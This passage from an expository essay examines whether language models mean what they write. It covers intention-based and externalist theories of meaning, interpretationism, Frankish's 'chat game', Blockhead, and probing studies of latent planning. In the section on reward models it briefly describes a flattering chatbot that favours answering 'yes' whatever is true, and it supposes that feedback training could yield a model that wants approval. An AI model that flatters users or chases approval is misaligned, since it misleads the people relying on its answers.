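That step may still require an intention. Ostertag quotes Saul Kripke, the American philosopher on whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely, as do Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark lacks that intention, so he does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention would have to be very slight, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic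 community, and that most speakers could not articulate it. They have no clear argument that models can have this intention, and they know of none that models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak as others do would not determine which of the two kinds of bat is meant. But the model's context-dependent activations might determine that, in which case the general intention would not have to.

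Grindrod thinks that both sides often ask the wrong question. Most of those writing about language models have applied philosophers' theories of how mental states come to be about things, rather than their separate theories of how words do. Grindrod expects models to fail the conditions set by theories of mental states. On one popular theory, a frog's brain state represents flies because it helps the frog catch them, which is how its ancestors survived. Predicting missing words does not seem to give a model any comparable function directed at the world. But it takes less for words to be about something than for thoughts, because a speaker can rely on a language that already exists.

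The British philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers know the person and can add to what others say about him. Consumers rely on the information already in circulation, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. It would depend on people who have met the bearers, but human consumers also depend on such people, and the names they use still refer.

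The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explained a word's meaning by the reasons people have kept reproducing it. Statements, for instance, survive as a form of speech because they often give hearers true beliefs. When an ant's trail spells "bat", the word's history played no part in producing the trail. Grindrod argues that a language model is different because its training made it sensitive to the circumstances in which people used each word, so the word's function helps explain why it appears in the output. A program that chose each word based only on the previous one would be too crude for that explanation. It is hard to say how much sensitivity is enough, however, because that program and a language model differ only in degree.

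Grindrod also acknowledges that ambiguity remains a problem. Evans himself kept a role for the speaker's intention, mainly to settle which of several people with the same name they were talking about. Words such as "that" often depend on pointing or tone of voice, which a model writing text cannot use.

Some defenders of models appeal instead to what happens inside the system. According to one proposal, "and" has its meaning because of its role in reasoning: anyone who accepts A and accepts B may infer "A and B", and anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer each part. A model that follows these rules would mean *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, without meaning anything. The rules amount to reasoning only if A and B are already claims that could be true or false.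 Emphasizing what is inside the speaker can also count against models. Baggio and Murphy start from that emphasis in *On the referential capacity of language models*, their rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen.

### What the designers intended

If meaning requires an intention, the intention could belong to the people who built the system. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler describes a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account and use the same bank, which sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to one of them because the programmers and staff set up a system for writing to customers. Likewise, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a true sentence without having intentions. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its developers designed it to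 give true and relevant answers.

Wheeler rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's proposal that a model joins the chains of communication in its training text. Wheeler thinks the texts serve only as data about word sequences, as a shelf of philosophy books would for someone counting how often "and" occurs. But the human origin of the data still matters in Wheeler's view. If an exact copy of ChatGPT came into existence by accident, without anyone designing it or training it on human writing, its sentences would not be true.

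This account has the advantage of placing the purpose in people, who certainly have purposes. But the bank's program has a record of which customer each message is for, and the thermostat has a sensor. In both cases, designers connected a particular thing in the world with a particular output. Nobody did that for Claude's answer about Madrid. Intending all the answers to be true also presupposes that they say something, so that intention can't easily explain what they say. Wheeler's evidence about how the model works is not strong either, because some of it comes from ChatGPT's own replies, which are at best summaries of published descriptions.

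A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the photocopier intended nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's text derives its meaning from human writing in a somewhat similar way, because training made the model sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the photocopy keeps Carson's meaning only because it keeps her text, whereas a model writes new sentences.

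### Saying "bat" for "racket"

The parties disagree about which of Stone and Stojnić's three incompatible claims to reject. Bender and her co-authors, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, reject the claim that chatbot talk is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose "Whole Hog Thesis" holds that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić complain that this leaves unclear what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be, and instead reject the claim that meaningful talk requires such intentions, whether the speaker is a person or a machine.

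Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. Suppose a tennis player wants to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat". She didn't say the word she intended, so intending to say a word is not sufficient for saying it. She also said "bat" without intending to, so the intention is not necessary either.

A word said by mistake also keeps its ordinary meaning. If a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae," her answer is false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point even if everyone can see what happened. Similarly, if a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for his child but sends it to a nurse, and the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The doctor meant nothing by the message to the nurse, but it would be bizarre to say that the nurse only imagined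 its meaning.

Stone and Stojnić replace intention with the mechanism that selects words. A speaker's mental dictionary has separate entries for the two words spelled "racket". The sports word goes back through French games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the word for a noise probably began as an imitation of one. Which word a speaker says depends on which entry her brain selects. The wind can make a sound like "Spain", but it doesn't produce a word because it selects no entry. A language model has something like entries in the patterns of activation that distinguish one sense from another, and training connects these patterns with the history of human use. Similarly, a chess program's outputs count as moves because its designers made it follow the rules, even though it doesn't intend to follow them.

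Stone and Stojnić's account leads to the same conclusion as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's about Sita and the cricket bat. Sita selected the word for the animal, so she said something false. The same explanation applies to "boot" if British and Canadian speakers have different entries for it. The examples meant to show that meaning requires an intention are therefore equally good evidence that it requires a particular kind of selection. The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and the words produced, which is similar to what Stone and Stojnić call selection. The remaining disagreement is about the representation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it must already have a content of its own, while Stone and Stojnić think a suitable causal history is enough.

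The argument from slips is limited because the quiz contestant did intend to speak English and answer the question, even though she didn't intend to say "rats". A critic could say that this general intention lets the conventions of English apply even to a wrong word, and that they might not apply to a system with no intentions at all. Stone and Stojnić can point to the chess program, but the critic may reply that its moves count as chess only because people use it to play.

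Pronouns are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić than single words. They argue that rules of grammar, not the speaker's intentions, settle what a pronoun refers to. Their evidence includes the odd sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher, but they report that people hear a mistake, because the parallel between the two halves matches "her" with Reagan. If the speaker's intention decided the reference, people should easily hear the sensible reading. But these judgements are delicate. Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that the sentence improves if the speaker stresses "her", and not every pronoun has a parallel to guide it. Their case that words keep their meaning without an intention is stronger than their case that whole sentences always do.

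### Whether a chatbot is trying to tell anyone anything

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbot talk is meaningful, but they think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Their reasons differ from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's.

To mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain, a speaker must aim to get that claim across. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a response, and it scores texts rather than claims. Stone and Stojnić describe a flattering system. A user asks it whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." The system answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It favours the word "yes" itself, whether or not it is agreeing with the user. They argue that nothing guarantees a reward model will consistently favour texts that express one particular claim.

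Stone and Stojnić also see no sign of the commitment that, for Bratman, distinguishes intentions from desires. A chatbot is trained to produce the text that scores best, and it is not clear that this commits it to any particular outcome. The ratings come from paid raters and don't concern the person the chatbot is talking to. They also mix accuracy with tone, agreeableness and much else. Grice further requires a speaker to intend her audience to believe something because they recognise that intention. Stone and Stojnić wonder what this requirement could even mean for a program that scores text.

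Stone and Stojnić argue that the same preferences still guide which answer a chatbot gives even when it first looks up documents or writes out its reasoning, as many now do. In their view, these extra steps make the output more coherent but don't make the chatbot better at recognising what the user needs to know.

These are good reasons not to assume that a chatbot has communicative intentions, but they do not show that it has none. The reward model is usually a training tool that the chatbot does not consult while answering, so the question is about the network that training produced. That network might come to represent particular claims, or what its user believes, because doing so helps it write text that people rate highly. Some training also rewards content directly. When a developer trains a model on math problems, the model may be rewarded only for a right answer, however it is worded.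 This is close to favouring texts that express one particular claim, though it involves no audience whose beliefs the model is trying to change. Whether a model's states commit it to anything likewise depends on its activations while it writes, not on how its training examples were scored.

### Meaning something and planning it

A speaker can produce meaningful words without meaning them, and can mean words she hadn't planned. The quiz contestant's sentence about rats was meaningful and false, but she did not mean that rats belong to the family Felidae. The guide meant it when she said "Madrid's the capital," but she hadn't planned to say it. In her prepared talk, she both planned her sentences and meant them.

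There is a fairly strong case that Claude's sentence about Madrid has its ordinary meaning. Slips show that words keep their meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to say them, and the examples that seemed to require an intention can be explained another way. So the sentence could be about Madrid even if Claude had no intention, and premise 1 of the argument from the missing message is doubtful unless "intentional" means said on purpose.

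It is much less certain that Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, it does if a state with that content explains why it wrote the sentence. By Grice's, it must also be trying to affect what the user believes. The arguments from tokens, training and reward models don't rule out that Claude meets either standard. Externalism about words doesn't establish that it does, since a word can refer to Madrid without its user meaning anything.

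Planning requires a state that concerns words the model has not yet written. Such a state would be relevant to whether Claude means what it writes, though the railway sign shows that it would not be enough for meaning. Researchers might find a state that stood for Madrid several words before "Madrid" appeared, and show that changing it changed the sentence accordingly. They would then have found an internal representation that helps explain an utterance, which is a large part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model cannot have. They would still need to show that the state was about the city and not just the token.

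## Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Some philosophers think that nobody needs to find such a state, because whether Claude intended to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain depends on how it behaves across many situations, just as we can tell what the tour guide intends without examining her brain. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument from the missing message is false, because an intention need not be an explicit representation of anything. Then even if premise 3 is true of every language model, the models' outputs could still be intentional.

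### Interpretationism and the intentional stance

Philosophers call this view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation, in this sense, makes accurate predictions in many different circumstances and is easy to use. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, since we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it. The idea that a woman buys coffee because she wants some is much better, since it predicts that she will want less after her third cup and more the next morning. Physics could in principle predict her movements more exactly, but nobody could do the calculation.

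People can be wrong about which explanation is good. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions by pattern-matching, and some users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. But its replies, including its blunders, could be predicted better from its rules than from any supposed beliefs. Interpretationists therefore deny that ELIZA had beliefs.

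Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that the system will do what it was built or evolved to do. We can also take the intentional stance, where we work out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, we can predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably walk towards it.

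Frankish sets out two restrictions that Dennett added. We should adopt the intentional stance only if it gives us predictions that we could not feasibly get from the other two stances, and we should attribute no richer content than those predictions need. The second restriction is why we attribute only a meagre belief to a thermostat. Within these limits, Dennett thought, a system that we can reliably predict in this way really is a believer. He wrote that Martians clever enough to reach Earth would have beliefs and desires "no matter what their internal structure", and the forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies this passage to language models. One reader replied that the stance we take towards a thermostat differs from the one we take towards a person, though we use the word "want" for both. So even if the stance works on a language model, we still have to ask which beliefs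 and desires it supports.

Frankish tried this on ChatGPT by asking where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married. It answered that he married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

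A rival explanation is that ChatGPT generally writes what is true. The two explanations make different predictions when ChatGPT is wrong. In another trial, it said that the wedding was in Paris. If it had then sent Sally to Paris, attributing that belief to it would have predicted its answers better than the truth did, but Frankish does not report what it said next. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point with an invented professor called Lu. If a model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard and then places Lu's office in Cambridge, it is still useful to say that the model believes the claim, though it would not be if the model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent.

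Intentions work in the same way. Suppose Claude begins an answer with "There are three reasons." If we credit it with an intention to give three reasons, we can predict that it won't stop after two. For an interpretationist, Claude can have this intention even if nothing in it represents the third reason yet, or if the only record of the plan is the word "three" on the page. Kleist's sentences fit this account too, because he behaved throughout like someone looking for an answer.

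### A name that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to solve a puzzle about names. The puzzle arises for anyone who thinks a language model is like a photocopier, with no beliefs or intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can account for a new sentence made from old parts, as when a name-swapping program turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564".

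A name that the model invents is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text had used the name for him, GPT-4 could not have taken that reference from there. In a second task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts that did not exist until it drew them, and uses those names to describe the picture.

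On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If the model has no intentions, somebody else must supply this one, and Lederman and Mahowald reject four candidates. The people who rated the model's answers in training are an unlikely source, because models without that training could probably do the task too. The developers might have built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if that stopped its names from referring. There might be no user, since a random text generator could produce the same request by chance. Relying on readers would make too many things count as meaningful. Readers could learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather, but the frog would not have said anything.

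If the model itself has intentions, the puzzle disappears. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as some evidence that models have intentions, though they also have some sympathy for the alternative that the invented names don't refer to anything.

The Robespierre case is weaker than it first appears because the description also fits his ally Saint-Just fairly well and, as in a game of twenty questions, we can't tell from the text alone whether GPT-4 had chosen anyone. The picture avoids this problem because its parts are visible. But if a model writes "I'll call the triangle on top Zib", the words "the triangle on top" may be enough to fix what "Zib" refers to, and those words already have their meanings from human use. Lederman and Mahowald rightly reply that anyone who says this needs a theory of naming without intentions. Such a theory seems possible, given the arguments that ordinary words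 keep their meaning without a speaker's intention.

### Frankish's chat game

Frankish adopts interpretationism partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt, yet concludes that they never tell anyone anything. He grants them millions of beliefs like the one about Balzac. But beliefs alone don't lead to action, so he asks what a model could want to achieve by writing.

Frankish uses a distinction from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. When the guide says "You should go," she says something, advises the tourist to go, and may convince him. People usually say things in order to do something further, such as advise or convince. Frankish finds no reason to attribute any such aim to a language model. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to stay alive and cooperate with others, so it makes sense that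 they want to inform and warn each other. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive or reproduce, and it gains nothing by informing a user about Balzac.

Frankish therefore has to explain how a system can seem to speak intentionally when it has no purpose in speaking. He compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for pleasure or to pass the time, but whose moves we can make sense of by attributing to it only the desire to play chess. Frankish proposes that a language model likewise wants only to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative person would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction, which suspends the rule about truth.

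On this account, Claude wrote that Madrid is the capital because it wanted to play the game and believed that the sentence was a good move. It thought the move was good because it believed that Madrid is the capital and that the user had asked for the capital. Claude therefore said something about Madrid intentionally but without a communicative intention, and it did not assert what it said or inform anyone of it.

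Frankish considers whether people might be playing the chat game too. He says that might be the simplest interpretation if we knew only their words. But people also act in ways that fit what they say, and to predict all their behaviour we have to attribute a much wider range of desires to them.

The argument from needs proves less than Frankish suggests. A chess computer has no needs either, but he still credits it with a desire. A lack of needs therefore can't rule out desires, and his case rests mainly on Dennett's rule against unnecessary content. Frankish must show that a desire to play the game predicts everything a desire to inform the user would. This is plausible for a chatbot that only answers questions, because a speaker who wanted to inform people and a player who imitated one would write nearly the same text.

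### Feedback and agents

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. They start by observing, as they think any user can, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then follow the usual connections between mental states. Someone who answers a question correctly generally knows the answer, and knowledge involves belief. Answering is also an action, and actions usually come from intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT makes assertions, gives advice and wants to answer users' questions. They treat behaviour as strong evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, so they are not interpretationists.

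They assume that people are good at detecting minds, but the users who confided in ELIZA evidently weren't. ELIZA could not do what current models do, so the comparison doesn't refute their argument, but it shows that a widespread impression of a mind needs testing. Some of the connections they draw are also weaker than others. For example, they suggest that we can infer a plan for answering from the fact that a system answers, even if we never observe the plan, but the guide who said "Madrid's the capital" without thinking first had no such plan.

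Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive about where a model's goals could come from. Natural selection gave hearts the function of circulating blood, and they argue that it would be arbitrary to accept that natural selection can create aims but deny that training can. Frankish, by contrast, regards training on human feedback as practice at the chat game. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a model could acquire desires without having any biological needs, but we can't tell from their argument which desires it would acquire. People reward answers that please them as well as answers that inform them, so feedback might produce a model that wants approval, or one that merely plays the game better.

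Agents are a more serious problem for Frankish. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it store notes, use tools and act over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville. These agents record their observations in ordinary sentences, reflect on these records and make plans that guide what they do next.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent finds that a file is missing and asks her to send it. If we say that the agent wants the file, we can predict that it would not have asked if it had found the file itself, that it may look elsewhere if she doesn't reply, and that it will use the file when it arrives. If we say only that it wants to play the chat game, we can predict only that it will write a suitable message. Frankish's own reason for attributing more than a desire to play the game to people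 was that their words fit the rest of what they do. The same is true of this agent, so its message looks like a genuine request.

The agent's goal comes from its user and may last only as long as the task, but employees often get goals in much the same way. The agent's having a goal doesn't show that the language model inside it has that goal when it runs without the notes and tools. There have also been few careful tests, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that there is little evidence yet on how memory, tools and action affect questions about a model's mind. Frankish may still be right about the chatbot he questioned in 2024 or earlier, but his argument doesn't extend to every system built on a language model.

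### The model and the character

An intention that explains the text well may still not be the model's. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model which predicts human writing well has to infer what sort of person probably wrote the text so far. It can then represent that person's beliefs and intentions, which shape the words that follow much as a real author's would.

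Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, and then had it generate new ones. About 31 per cent of the new articles fitted an A author, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed everything. A probe of the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89 per cent of the time.

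The network as a whole did not believe A or B, since it contradicted itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that it had no communicative intentions of its own, though it could imitate an author who had them. It normally did not start with a particular author, either. Each randomly drawn word narrowed down who the author could be, and later words had to fit the remaining possibilities.

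Something similar happens in larger models. Andreas describes a test of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and was below 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The model's weights were the same each time, so the prompt affected which information the model used.

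Developers now train chatbots to write as one character in nearly every conversation. Claude says that Madrid is the capital of Spain no matter who asks, unless somebody asks it to pretend. Andreas denies that a whole network has beliefs because it contradicts itself from one text to another. That reason is therefore weaker for Claude than for the encyclopedia network. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating a model as a unified subject with stable beliefs and goals, which first-person replies encourage people to do.

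Suppose a user asks Claude to play a guide who thinks Barcelona is the capital of Spain. We can use the guide's belief to predict that the guide will send tourists to Barcelona to see the parliament. But to predict that Claude will say "Madrid" once the user ends the game, we also have to credit Claude with its own belief. Similarly, when a villain in a novel lies, we attribute the intention to deceive to the villain, not the novelist.

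The helpful assistant called Claude might be a character that the network plays by default. An interpretationist can test this by looking for patterns that persist when the role changes. The model's knowledge about Spain persists through most roles, because it comes back when the role ends, but an eagerness to help might not persist. If Frankish is right, the desire to play the chat game also persists, since pretending only changes the game's rules. On his view, many of the other desires in the text belong to characters.

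Even then, it isn't obvious what has the intention. Frankish mentions three candidates: the abstract model, a copy of it running on a particular computer, and the activity of that copy during one conversation. He rejects the first because an abstract thing can't cause anything. The third seems the most natural choice, because an intention to answer this user's question about Spain helps us predict only this conversation. Thousands of conversations can use the same weights at once, and the intentions in one need not appear in any other.

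### A table with every answer in it

The American philosopher Ned Block devised an objection to any view that judges minds by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that contains a table of every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible reply to each. When a user types something, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply listed beside it. It would answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as readily as Claude does, and it would pass Frankish's Balzac test. Yet most people would say that it has no beliefs or intentions.

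Nobody could build this table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts only 100 tokens long is

100,000^100 = 10^500

whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model has to produce suitable replies with vastly less storage, so it can't have a separate entry for every conversation. Whatever else is true of Claude, it isn't Blockhead.

Cappelen and Dever think this is enough. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, they say, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make him less likely to be the murderer. Blockhead shows only that something without a mind could give good answers, and anyone who thinks Claude is such a thing must say what it lacks.

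Interpretationists can't reply in this way, because they claim that a system has intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well, and that claim covers imaginary machines too. Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA is better explained as a lookup table, but this answer doesn't work for Blockhead. We could predict ELIZA's mistakes from its rules, whereas Blockhead makes no mistakes that reveal how it works, and knowing that it uses a table doesn't help us predict its next reply unless we can read the entry. We could predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance.

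An interpretationist could accept that Blockhead has beliefs and intentions, but it seems better to say what is wrong with it. Blockhead does have messages stored in advance, since every reply is in its table word for word before the conversation starts, but its replies are unconnected. The entry that places Balzac's wedding in Berdychiv and the entry that sends Sally there are separate, and someone could change either without affecting the other. When a person gives both answers, we assume that the same belief produced them. An interpretationist who requires such a common cause can deny that Blockhead has beliefs, but must then accept that what happens inside a system matters.

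### What a look inside could change

Many supporters of attributing minds to models expect little from evidence about a model's internal workings. Lederman and Mahowald compare this research with neuroscience, which hasn't led interpretationists to doubt that people have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. Researchers may discover that a unit in an image-recognising network responds most strongly to pictures that look to them like dogs' snouts. But "dog's snout" is the researchers' description, and something else must make it true that the unit represents snouts. Millière and Buckner, however, think that cases like Blockhead make internal evidence necessary, because good performance alone doesn't show what abilities produced it.

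Interpretationists have their own reason to look inside a model: they want explanations that hold in many circumstances, and nobody can test a model in all of them. Lederman and Mahowald mention models that seem to judge whether one sentence follows from another but rely on accidental cues in the wording. Someone who found such a cue in a model's processing could predict unseen errors, and understanding would become a worse explanation of the model's judgements. Similarly, a desire to inform users and a desire to agree with them predict the same answer whenever the user is right. Evidence from the model's processing that favoured one of these desires would help to predict what the model will say when the user is wrong.

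Researchers could also test whether the model's answers have a common cause. Suppose they found a state in the model that seemed to represent the place of Balzac's wedding, and changed it from Berdychiv to Rome. If the model then said that Balzac was in Rome that day, put his bride there too and told Sally to go to Italy, that one state would be a cause of all three answers. If only the sentence about the wedding changed, the belief that Frankish attributes would still be a convenient summary of what the model says, but this state would not explain why its answers are consistent.

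## Reading the coming text from a model's activations

According to premise 3 of the argument from the missing message, a language model has no explicit representation of its message before it starts to write. One way to test this is to record a model's activations at some point, let the model continue, and find out how much of the later text someone could predict from the recording.

### Why training can reward preparation

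Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token, so one might expect the activations at each position to hold only what the next token requires. But the training algorithm tries to reduce the total error over a whole stretch of text:

L = ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n)

Here ℓ(i), the loss at position i, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Attention lets later positions draw on h(i), the activations at position i, so a small change in h(i) affects more than one part of the total:

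∂L/∂h(i) = ∂ℓ(i)/∂h(i) + Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂h(i)

The first term is the effect on the prediction of the next token. The sum over every later position j is the effect on later predictions, and training responds to it as well as to the first term.

In the sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid", the network can predict "is" after "Spain" without looking up the capital. Looking it up at "Spain" might use some of the network's capacity and lower the probability of "is" from 0.9 to 0.8, but raise the probability of "Madrid" at the next position from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss would then rise by 0.12 at "Spain" and fall by 0.59 at "is", so training would favour the early look-up.

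Pretraining may still reward planning only weakly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that the training text always supplies the correct earlier words. If the text reads "an accountant" and the model predicted "a", the next prediction still starts from "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. They suggest that a model faces more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where it has to continue from its own words.

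### Preparation and by-products

A later position may also benefit from earlier computation that was not done to prepare for it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why earlier computation helps later. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help later, even though it does not help with the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

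To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues trained short-sighted models by removing the sum from the formula above. Such a model can still look back at its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to help predict later tokens. An ordinary model's advantage over a short-sighted one therefore measures pre-caching.

They first built an artificial task in which a network reads a series of random numbers. It usually only has to repeat the latest one, but at random moments it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. The sum is much easier if the network has already calculated the function for each number as it arrived. An ordinary network learned to do this even when the sum came up only once in a hundred times. Its error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for a short-sighted network and 1.26 for one that always answered zero.

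The difference was small with ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on passages of 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the short-sighted one, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The short-sighted model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. The gap grew with size in the Pythia family of models, but the largest tested had only 2.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for preparing a long answer.

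Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in very small models they trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for short-sighted ones. They blocked more of the training signal than Wu and colleagues, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The short-sighted models represented simple grammar about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for broader information, such as how far into the story a passage came.

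Premise 3 is false if a state represents the whole answer and guides the words, whether training produced that state to help with later tokens or because the first token already required it. A network whose first word must be either "Madrid" or "Barcelona" has to compute the answer before producing that word. But if breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions use, there is less reason to expect states that concern words far ahead.

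### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations at the end of a question about capitals contain the answer. She asks the model 1,000 questions, saves the activations h at each question mark, and notes which city each answer names. She then trains a probe on 800 of these pairs. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by a table of weights, W, adds a constant for each city, b, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

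P(city) = softmax(Wh + b)

This training changes only W and b, not the language model. She then tests the probe on the remaining 200 questions.

The probe's score means little without a baseline. If 30 per cent of the answers are "Madrid", a probe that outputs "Madrid" whatever the activations will be right 30 per cent of the time. A stricter baseline is a predictor that is given only the words of the question, because anyone who knows Spain's capital can predict "Madrid" from the word "Spain". The probe must also be fairly simple. A powerful one might learn to map countries to their capitals, and its success would then show only that the activations contain the country.

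### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict several tokens ahead from the activations at a single position and layer of the language model GPT-J-6B. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", for example, and they wanted to know whether the activations at "in" already contained "York". Their best method moved these activations into an unrelated prompt, which they had tuned to bring out the information, and let the model continue. At the best layers, this produced the right later token more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a table listing the token that most often follows each token.

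This result is more modest than it sounds, because the method supplied the real tokens in between, so the model already had "New" when it produced "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. For the token after next, accuracy was 95 per cent where the model was at least 90 per cent confident of its next token, and 26 per cent where its confidence was below 30 per cent. This pattern suggests that the method was picking up familiar names and phrases, which a model can complete without planning the sentence.

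In ordinary text, a model's activations seem to carry little information about tokens more than a few positions ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of newer models and found that accuracy fell with each additional token ahead. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is. They used only 1,000 passages for training, so a better probe might have found more.

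Rofin and colleagues examined what such probes rely on. They compared the effects of many activation patterns on the next token and on later tokens in Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights. Probes for tokens up to five places further ahead relied less on the patterns that mainly affected later tokens. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least on average, but does not rule out preparation in the occasional sentence that needs it.

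### A whole response

A plan for an answer need not specify any particular word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, therefore looked for general features of a response in the activations for the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their main tests used eight open models with seven or eight billion weights, four trained to follow instructions and four only pretrained.

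The researchers probed for the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution to a math problem, the animal that a story would introduce, and the option that the model would choose after explaining itself. They also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct and whether the model would correctly agree or disagree with a factual claim. In the animal test, a prompt gave the first sentence of a story, such as one about a car named Dependable, and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. One model wrote about a chatty parrot. The probe had to pick the animal from four possibilities using only the prompt's activations.

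Small probes did better than chance on all six features, even on prompts from a different collection than the one they were trained on. Within each family of models, the probes did better on larger models. When the team asked models to estimate the length of their own coming answers, the estimates were far worse than the probe's. This may not count against calling the information an intention. Anscombe held that people know what they are doing without observing it, but a person could hardly say how many words she is about to use either.

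The main weakness is that, for the animals and the multiple-choice answers, Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing rather than with a predictor that had read the prompt. If a story begins beside a pond, a reader could guess that the animal is likely to be a frog without looking inside the model.

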